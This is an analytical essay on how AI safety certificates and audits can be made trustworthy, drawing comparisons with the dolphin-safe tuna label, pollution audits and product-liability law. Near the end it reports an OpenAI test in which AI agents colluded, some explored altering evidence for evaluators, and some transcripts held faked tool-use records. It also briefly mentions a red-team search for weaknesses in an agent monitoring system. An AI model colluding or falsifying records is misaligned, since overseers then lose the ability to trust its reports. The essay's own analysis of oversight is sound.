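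An assessor with direct access to the stored model and the computer logs depends less on what people say. The logs should record when each test ran and on which version, and the assessor can rerun the test to check that the score is about the same. This is strong evidence that the test took place, but the reported result may still be unrepresentative. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a model near the safety limit might have an even chance of passing each time. A developer that ran the test five times would then have a 97% chance of at least one pass, and it could keep the log of a passing run and delete the others.

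Catching this requires continuous monitoring, which means a record of every run, made as it happens and stored where the developer can't edit it. Even a complete record wouldn't show that the test was worth running. If the questions had little to do with making a weapon, the developer could follow its announced method exactly and the buyer would still know almost nothing about the danger.

### Four levels of assurance

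*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, trusts the company less and stays longer.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor can rule out | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Some faults in that system, if the company's information is accurate | The most that current practice reaches; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI generally |
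| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a view of the whole company | More faults, including in how the company manages risk, with less reliance on its statements | Recommended for the leading developers, to be reached soon |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | More still, because the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Any deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

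Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 might find an honest mistake, such as a test run on the wrong version, but a developer could probably still hide a result on purpose. A buyer who reads that an audit "found no problems" needs to know its level to judge how reassuring that is.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including models used only internally, which certificates leave out when their scope lists only commercial products. They want each finding to come with conditions and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, because a change to the model can make a correct audit misleading within days or weeks.

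Some of the nearly fifty people listed as authors work for organisations that assess AI or may profit from more AI assessment, such as METR, the safety-testing company UL Solutions and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. This is a reason for caution, though the paper openly acknowledges how little current audits can establish. The best-audited developers would not have to do anything new to meet its recommended baseline, but all others would have to do a good deal more.

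### What the developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work, test the same claim by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum believes these assessments complement rather than replace the developer's internal safety work.

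According to the report, an assessor who reruns a test to confirm a result needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Rerunning the test also takes time and computing power and may expose trade secrets, and the model's answers will vary somewhat anyway. Reviewing the test's design takes fewer resources. A reviewer might notice that a biology test measures general knowledge of microbes but little of what is needed to make a weapon. A design review can't, however, catch mistakes made in running the test.

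The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who decides how much outsiders examine. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and suggests that a few targeted checks may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, and it resembles the rule that tuna boats need an observer only where the risk to dolphins is high. But the evidence that a model is far from the threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. If those tests understate the danger, the developer will order a light check for a model that needs a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues object that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and widen the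 scope when they find something concerning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR went to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but was not on the project.

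METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report listing the data the team saw, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called the access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. The team therefore relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

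Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

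Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

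This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because if faster AI research is the danger, publishing a guide to it could make the danger worse. But a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material needed protecting. As a partial answer, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator who had read the full report could at least say whether the public version was fair.

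According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so nobody outside the company can say whether the result would have been embarrassing. The equivalent on a tuna boat would be a captain who could send the observer below deck for one haul, though METR was at least free to report the cancellation.

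The access did allow METR to compare a public statement with the private evidence behind it. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

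The August statement was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate, so an auditor who checked only whether it matched the company's records might well have passed it. Only someone who had read the private version and knew how much depended on the number two could see that the public wording understated the pace. The true figure is still uncertain, since METR's range extends well below two. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its earlier filing had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

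The same company had asked for the scrutiny and, as far as is known, gave METR accurate data. METR's findings are therefore a poor guide to what assessors could learn at a developer that wanted to deceive them.

### When the audit reports look alike

A check can also fail because of the auditor. *Delve*, a March 2026 piece by an anonymous author called deepdelver, accused a company of the same name of faking the evidence for security certificates. The company sells software that helps other companies prepare for audits, including SOC 2. In this American security audit, an accounting firm checks a company's controls and writes a report that the company shows to its customers.

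The author worked for one of Delve's clients and wrote the article with people from other clients. It alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, which clients only had to click to accept. The article also claims that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor reviewed the evidence, that the audit firms then simply signed, and that hundreds of clients received near-identical reports. More than 99% of the clients reportedly used one of two audit firms over a six-month period.

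Delve denied the accusations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors, according to deepdelver. These are still the allegations of one anonymous and plainly angry customer. Other people can compare the leaked reports, because deepdelver published links to them, but the claims about what Delve's managers knew are much harder to check.

If the account is accurate, a buyer reading one client's report would have had little chance of spotting the problem, because a template looks normal until someone compares many reports. AI certifiers could make that comparison possible by filing every audit report with a body that searches for repeated wording, identical test results and auditors who never fail anyone. Some repetition is innocent, since auditors use standard language and companies often have similar controls, but word-for-word identical findings at two companies would warrant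 follow-up.

According to the article, the author's company knew that the ready-made policies contained false statements about its security, but adopted them because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It had bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, and it needed the report to sell its product. A client in that position may prefer a quick auditor to a good one.

### Who pays the auditor

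The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the next year's work.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator at 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

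Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. The effect held when the researchers compared the same auditors under both systems, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Plants under the new system also polluted less, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

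The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Random rechecks can be effective even when there are few of them. If engineers recheck one report in five, they have an 89% chance of picking at least one of an auditor's ten falsified reports.

The Illinois law that requires audits of AI developers from 2028 bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The ban is useful, but it wouldn't remove the pressure that auditors faced in Gujarat, because the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. A state agency could instead assign the auditors and collect the fees. But few qualified auditors are available, and the developers have hired many of the people who could do the work.

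METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also lists access and free model use from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that depends on invitations has something to lose by being too critical, as METR concedes in its November report. METR also discloses in the report that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

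The consulting company Accenture is another of Anthropic's evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust AI products. The Gujarat experiment suggests taking this kind of interest seriously, though it doesn't make Accenture's evaluators dishonest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators and protect their independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

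Pollution is easier to recheck than AI safety because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and take another reading. AI evaluations with clear scoring are fairly close to this, and a certifier could pay a second team to repeat a small random sample of them. Judgements such as whether a safety plan is adequate can't be rechecked this way.

### Proving how a model was made

A developer could also give outsiders technical proof that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Altering a single character in the file changes the fingerprint. The developer in the earlier example could publish fingerprints of its model, test questions and logs on 31 May. An assessor who received the files in August could confirm that they had not changed since. The fingerprints would not show that the logs were accurate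 or complete when the developer fingerprinted them.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a way to test a model inside a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware signs the result. This lets the developer keep the model secret from the auditor, and the auditor keep the test questions secret from the developer. The team built a working prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1. A signed result would prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would have to run its public service on protected hardware too. The signature also wouldn't show how many times the developer had tried before.

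The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called *TEE.fail* to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. A dishonest developer that owns its data centre already has physical access, whereas a thief would first have to get inside.

Proving how someone trained a model is harder. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, describes how to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model without revealing either. For a network with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. The largest language models have many thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes many steps. Rerunning randomly chosen stretches of the training and comparing the results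 takes less computation, but the checker needs the data and suitable chips. Different chips can also produce slightly different numbers, so the checker has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

A practical proof of this kind would help a scheme such as Fairly Trained, which now relies mainly on what developers submit about their training data. But a developer could still get around it by using text written by another model that was trained on unlicensed books, because the proof would correctly show that the books themselves were not in the data.

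For now these tools can support an audit by showing that a file is unchanged or that a particular test ran, but they can't show that a frontier developer recorded every training run or reported every bad result. This is largely why, in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest assurance levels not yet achievable and asked governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research needed to reach them.

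### An observer on every vessel

The closest match to the tuna observers is what Anthropic calls embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

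Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is a bit generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, while METR's people are at Anthropic by invitation. A real equivalent of the tuna programme would put evaluators in every frontier developer, whether or not it wanted them. They would work for a body that the developers couldn't dismiss, follow every large model from the start of training, including those never released, and keep their own record of the tests. On a tuna boat, the observer decides whether a storage well is dolphin-safe, and the captain has no right to redact any part of the form.

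Even that programme would be less conclusive than the one at sea. A dolphin set happens in one place over a few hours, and one person on deck can watch most of it. An AI developer's work consists of thousands of computer jobs, many running at once, along with meetings, messages and the actions of AI agents. Six people would have to rely on automatic monitoring for nearly all of it, and the monitoring can fail. Earlier in 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

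A tuna observer also has a fairly simple thing to count, so two observers who see the same dead dolphin should write down the same number. METR's team, however, was not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was moving, even though its members had seen the same data. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said in October, according to EconoTimes, that assessors use such different methods that their results are hard to compare. She also said that an assessor who tests a model without the software around it may miss how the complete agent behaves.

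AI evaluators have one advantage over observers on tuna boats, because their evidence can be preserved. If a crew throws a dead dolphin overboard and the observer misses it, the evidence is gone. A developer can keep a copy of each model and the logs of every test, and another team can examine them years later. A certificate could require developers to store both, so that assessors could recheck old claims when they had better tests.

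## Deciding what buyers and regulators may conclude

About half of American adults think "dolphin safe" means that no dolphin was hurt or killed in catching the tuna. Far fewer think it means that nobody set a net around dolphins, which is the main condition of the US label. Buyers of AI may likewise read a certificate about a developer's practices as a promise about its models. Lawmakers can make that mistake more harmful by giving certified companies advantages in court or in bidding for public contracts.

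### What shoppers think the tuna label means

*Dolphin Safe National Survey* (Bolger, 2016) reports interviews in which 1,000 American adults chose among three possible meanings of the label. Fifty-two percent chose that no dolphins were injured or killed, 14% that dolphins were not encircled and then released, and 22% that the can was guaranteed to contain no dolphin meat. Canned tuna has never contained dolphin meat, according to NOAA Fisheries.

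The 52% were partly right, because a dolphin death in the haul disqualifies the tuna. No answer option combined the rule about deaths with the rule about nets, so even someone who knew the legal definition could pick only half of it. But many people seem to expect more than the label can guarantee. 71% would feel deceived if they learned that a dolphin had been killed or injured in catching their labelled tuna, and such deaths can go unrecorded.

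The survey has weaknesses. The published slides don't list a sponsor, and some later questions are leading. One offered a choice between "dolphin safe" tuna that causes over 90,000 deaths and "ocean safe" tuna that causes fewer than 1,000 dolphin deaths. The second option, which 79% preferred, closely matches the eastern Pacific fishery that sets nets on dolphins. The question about what the label means comes earlier in the slides and is more neutral, so its results are more reliable.

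Sales data suggest that shoppers cared about the label and believed it. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) used monthly checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets from April 1988 to December 1995. It modelled how shoppers divided their spending among canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat, allowing for prices, advertising, news coverage and holidays. Tuna's share was falling throughout, and it dropped further when LaBudde's video came out. The label slowed the fall, and by the end of 1995 tuna's share was roughly 1% higher than the model predicted it would have been without the label.

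The effect built up over about 18 months. Teisl and colleagues suggest that some shoppers were slow to notice the label and others to believe it. Two earlier studies, which had only 30 months of data from after the label was introduced, had found no significant effect.

Virtually all canned tuna carried the label after 1990, so the team could not compare labelled cans with unlabelled ones, and their result depends on timing. The model fitted best when the change began in April 1990, but the canners made their pledge that same month, and the pledge alone might have won back some shoppers. The sales data also can't show whether shoppers were right to believe the label, because a false label that everybody believed would have sold just as much tuna.

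### When every can has the label

The dolphin-safe label no longer helps shoppers choose between sellers, because nearly every can carries it. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service reports that almost all firms began labelling their tuna in 1990, when the three largest canners had 84% of the market. Watson (2015), in *'Dolphin Safe' Labels On Canned Tuna Are A Fraud*, put the share of labelled tuna in grocery stores at about 98%. The article attacks the label, but NOAA has said much the same about how common it is. A shopper comparing two cans will usually find the label on both, even if an observer watched one catch and only the captain vouched for the other.

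This could be a sign of success. If every canner stopped buying tuna from dolphin sets, the label changed the whole market, and shoppers no longer need it to avoid such tuna. However, a canner that does better than the minimum needs another way to show it. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may likewise stop distinguishing large AI developers from one another, since most already have one.

A label can also be accurate because the problem never arose. Brown studied the British market and found that virtually all canned tuna there was labelled dolphin-safe, although almost all of it was skipjack and had no part in the eastern Pacific dolphin problem. He thought the scheme might be more of a marketing ploy than a response to public pressure. The maker of a speech-transcription tool could also truthfully advertise that its model had never helped anyone build a weapon. A buyer should ask how likely the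 harm was before the developer took any precautions.

### Lawsuits over what the label implies

American shoppers have sued several companies over the difference between what the label legally means and what they thought it meant. In 2019, buyers challenged StarKist's "100% dolphin-safe" marketing. The buyers said they had believed that no dolphins were harmed and that StarKist held itself to a higher standard than federal law required, according to Bloomberg Law's *StarKist Loses Bid to Dismiss Suit Over 'Dolphin Safe' Label* (2019). In *Gardner v. StarKist Co* (2019), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed.

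Orrick took the same approach in *Wright v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (2023). Melinda Wright had paid $15 for eight cans of Costco's albacore. Costco pointed out that she had not accused it of breaking the labelling law or alleged that any dolphin had died for her tuna. Orrick answered that the case was about Costco's own promises. The packaging had Costco's own dolphin-safe logo and claims such as "100% Traceable from Sea to Shelf". Wright said she would not have bought the tuna if she had known the truth. Orrick thought the logo would lead a reasonable consumer to believe that catching the tuna had not harmed dolphins.

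At this stage a judge has to treat the buyer's allegations as true, so Orrick decided only that her claims were plausible. The other suits did not resolve the question either. The StarKist buyers and the company agreed to end their case in November 2021 (*Gardner v. StarKist stipulation for dismissal*, 2021). The named buyers gave up their own claims permanently, but other shoppers could still sue. A case against Chicken of the Sea ended on the same terms that month (Truth in Advertising's *Chicken of the Sea's Dolphin-Safe Claims*). A suit against Bumble Bee survived the company's first attempt to end it but stopped when the company went bankrupt (Law360's *Gardner et al v. Starkist Co*). The supermarket chain ALDI settled in August 2023, after a judge refused to dismiss the case (SeafoodSource's *ALDI settles dolphin safe lawsuit, enters mediation in separate sustainability claims suit*).

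In 2012 the Animal Legal Defense Fund asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to stop the three big canners from making such claims. The group's *Petitions FTC to Investigate Deceptive Claims of Top Three Tuna Suppliers* lists the matter as closed. Costco told the court that the FTC had declined to take enforcement action based on a gap between the legal definition of "dolphin-safe" and what consumers understand it to mean. Orrick noted that Costco was quoting an FTC staff letter, which did not bind the commission.

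Judging by these cases, an AI developer may follow a certificate's rules exactly and still have to defend what its advertising led customers to believe. The more safety claims it adds in its own words, the more easily a customer can argue that it promised more than the certificate covers.

### How AI labels change trust

People say in surveys that they want certificates. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advice said professional designations or certification were very important when they looked for an adviser. Experiments on the effects of labels have had less consistent results.

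For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. Labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection in particular.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which people read about AI systems with or without a "Trustworthy AI" label. The label increased both trust and the intention to use the system, and a version that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. This could hurt a small developer whose model is just as good but who can't afford the audit. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct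 messages. They were 28 years old on average, and most lived in Germany. They reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do with a real product.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one possible explanation for the conflicting results, which is that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and change little when people already trust it completely or not at all.

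A label helps people trust the right systems only if it raises trust in reliable systems more than in unreliable ones. None of this shows that labels do so. A label that raises trust in both equally makes buyers of the unreliable system worse off.

Adding a warning to the label may not solve this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some participants saw no label, some saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, and others saw a warning about flattery, with or without a description of its effects. The warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and barely changed how far people followed the AI's advice. A certificate's small print could likewise change what buyers think of a model without changing how much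 they rely on it.

Information about quality may help buyers more than a general warning. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a simulated market where some AI systems had hidden defects and even partial disclosure could improve buyers' choices. This suggests giving buyers a few facts relevant to their decision, such as how often a system fails on tasks like theirs.

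### When a certificate brings legal benefits

A shopper who misreads a label can buy different tuna next time. A legal benefit granted by mistake is harder to undo, because it can decide which companies may sell a product or whether an injured person can win compensation.

Under the EU's AI Act, following a recognised European standard brings a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance must show why. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and authorities can still investigate. They can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous. This is sensible because companies should get credit for following the rules, but the rules may not cover every danger.

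California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's original version offered developers of certified models a larger benefit, a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that the models caused. Later bills call such certifiers independent verification organisations. Some of these bills offer only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which an injured person can try to disprove.

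Suppose a certified model gives a patient dangerous advice because of a flaw that the developer knew about but the certifier's tests missed. If certification is a complete defence, the patient could lose simply because the certificate was valid. If it creates only a rebuttable presumption, the patient could win by proving what the developer knew, but would need access to the company's records.

Supporters argue that developers need a reward for getting certified. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) says that companies that invest heavily in safety can't reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that merely claim to be responsible. A careful company that pays for testing may lose money if its rival pays only for advertising. A legal benefit could offset that loss. Developers would also know in advance what a court is likely to accept as reasonable care, and private certifiers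 could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

This is a good case for some reward, but a weak one for a complete defence against lawsuits. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers in a race already have reasons to overstate their performance and their commitment to responsible practices. Protection from lawsuits would add another reason, and would remove a reason to look for dangers that the certifier's tests had missed. In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp cites a study of medical devices in which lawsuits temporarily reduced the number of new products but also led companies to develop safer ones.

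In an essay published by the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, Depp opposes government licensing of AI. He warns that a certificate could become both a marketing tool and a legal shield, and that jurors might mistake it for a government guarantee. The Supreme Court has reached different conclusions about whether federal approval protects makers of medical products from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* it barred claims about the design and labelling of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved before sale, because Congress had prohibited states from setting different requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* it let a patient sue over a drug's FDA-approved warning, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. Orrick rejected Costco's argument that federal law displaced the legal claims about its tuna. Lawmakers who create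 an AI certificate should therefore say explicitly what happens when a certified model injures somebody.

Public purchasing can also give certified developers an advantage. Depp accepts that a government may demand evidence about the AI it buys, which differs from requiring every developer to get permission to sell. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets a public buyer require a label as proof only if the label's criteria relate to what it is buying and come from a third party that the bidder doesn't control. The buyer must also accept equivalent labels.

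These conditions help, but the buyer still has to read the certificate's scope. If a tender gives ten points for any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company certified only for helping customers use another company's AI tool gets the same ten points as a developer certified for its own models. The buyer would do better to request and score results on the model and task in question.

### How much harm remains

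A little arithmetic shows why a certificate needs both a good method and good audits. Suppose a share *p* of the companies applying for a certificate really follow the required method. An audit catches a share *d* of the others and passes everyone else. The share of certified companies that follow the method is then

*c* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If the method removes a share *e* of the harm a company would otherwise cause, certified companies still cause 1 − *ce* of that harm. All the numbers in this table are invented.

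| Case | Follow the method (*p*) | Cheats caught (*d*) | Harm removed by the method (*e*) | Certified companies that comply (*c*) | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Better audits | 60% | 90% | 40% | 93.75% | 62.5% |
| Perfect audits | 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Better method | 60% | 50% | 80% | 75% | 40% |
| Better method, but audits catch nobody | 60% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 52% |

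In the starting case, 60 of 100 applicants follow the method, which removes 40% of the harm. The audit catches 20 of the 40 that don't, so 80 companies are certified, and their total harm is 70% of what it would be if none followed the method. Raising the audit's detection rate from 50% to 90% lowers that figure only to 62.5%, and even a perfect audit would leave it at 60%. Keeping the original audit but doubling the method's effect, so that it removes 80% of the harm, lowers the figure to 40%.

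Better audits matter more when few companies comply. If only 10% of applicants follow the method and the other starting values stay the same, 93% of the harm remains. Raising the detection rate to 90% reduces that to 79%, while doubling the method's effect reduces it only to 85%. A certifier therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many applicants already comply before deciding whether to spend money on auditors or on research into better methods.

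The formula assumes that every company would cause the same amount of harm without the method, and that the method works equally well for all companies that follow it and doesn't benefit those that don't. It also assumes that audits never fail an honest company and never lead a dishonest one to change. This last assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the polluting plants in Gujarat cut their emissions when their auditors became more honest. The formula also leaves out harm from companies that never apply.

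A legal benefit could change *p* in either direction. It might persuade more companies to adopt the method, or attract applicants who mainly want protection from lawsuits. If the method makes things worse, as a rule that teaches models to hide their intentions might, *e* is negative and catching more cheats increases the harm.

For AI developers, *e* is the hardest number to estimate. An auditor can estimate *p* and *d* by rechecking a random sample of applicants, but nobody knows how much harm a typical safety framework prevents. Until somebody does, a certificate shouldn't imply a particular reduction in risk.

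### Two wordings for the same audit

Suppose an imaginary developer, Northfield AI, hires an imaginary auditor, Calder Assurance, to check how it tested a model called Heron 2.1. Northfield might then put this on its website:

> Northfield AI is certified for safe and responsible AI. Independent experts have verified that we rigorously test our models before release, so you can deploy them with confidence.

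Calder did verify that Northfield tested a model before releasing it. But the statement refers to "our models" when Calder examined only one, and it calls the testing "rigorous" when Calder checked only whether it took place. The last few words draw the conclusion that the audit can't support. An accurate certificate would be longer:

> Calder Assurance confirmed that Northfield AI ran the 12 evaluations listed in Annex A on Heron 2.1 before releasing it on 1 February 2027. Calder chose which records to inspect and repeated three of the evaluations. In 3,000 attempts across 150 scenarios, Calder's testers got the model to write working malware six times. These results apply to Heron 2.1 on Northfield's own servers, with its safeguards on. They do not cover other models, retrained copies, customers' agents or models that Northfield uses only internally. Calder has not established how often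 Heron 2.1 causes harm in ordinary use. Northfield chose and paid Calder, and did not let it see the training data. This certificate expires on 1 February 2028, or earlier if Northfield changes the model. Calder will list any withdrawal in its public register.

A purchasing officer can use almost every line of this certificate. A bank that wants to connect Heron to its payment system can see that nobody tested it there. A customer can check that its model version matches the one listed and decide whether six successes in 3,000 attempts are too many.

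Most people won't read that much, so the website also needs a short version, such as "Calder Assurance confirmed that Northfield ran 12 listed tests on Heron 2.1 before release. It did not certify that the model is safe." The word "verified" would be a bad substitute because people seem to understand verification seals poorly.

### What would justify a stronger claim

Northfield could honestly say more if it met four conditions:

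- **The certificate names each model.** One company's models can behave very differently, so a claim about all of Northfield's models needs results for each of them.
- **It reports measured results against a limit set in advance.** Six successes in 3,000 attempts is a rate of 0.2%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4%, and higher if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Calder should allow for this before it certifies that the rate is below the limit.
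- **Somebody other than Northfield chooses the assessor.** A regulator or a group of buyers could assign Calder and pay it from a common fund, so that it doesn't depend on Northfield for next year's work.
- **The certificate expires, and the certifier can withdraw it.** Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors for high-risk systems last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system. Northfield's certificate should end sooner if the model changes.

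The assessor also needs reliable records. Depp describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with one another. Some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. Outside investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained faked records of tool use. A failure rate calculated from such records could be wrong even if everyone at the company was honest, so Calder should keep its own logs where the model can't reach them.

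Withdrawing a certificate only works if buyers hear about it. A hospital could require Northfield to report a withdrawal within a day, and could reserve the right to stop using the model. Any legal benefit of the certificate should end when it is withdrawn, so a developer that loses its certificate in March can't use it as a defence for an injury its model causes in June.

If Northfield met all these conditions, Calder could certify that Heron 2.1 had stayed below a stated failure rate on the kinds of attacks it tried. A hospital could then reasonably skip repeating those attacks. It would still have to test the model with its own software and on the kinds of questions its doctors ask.
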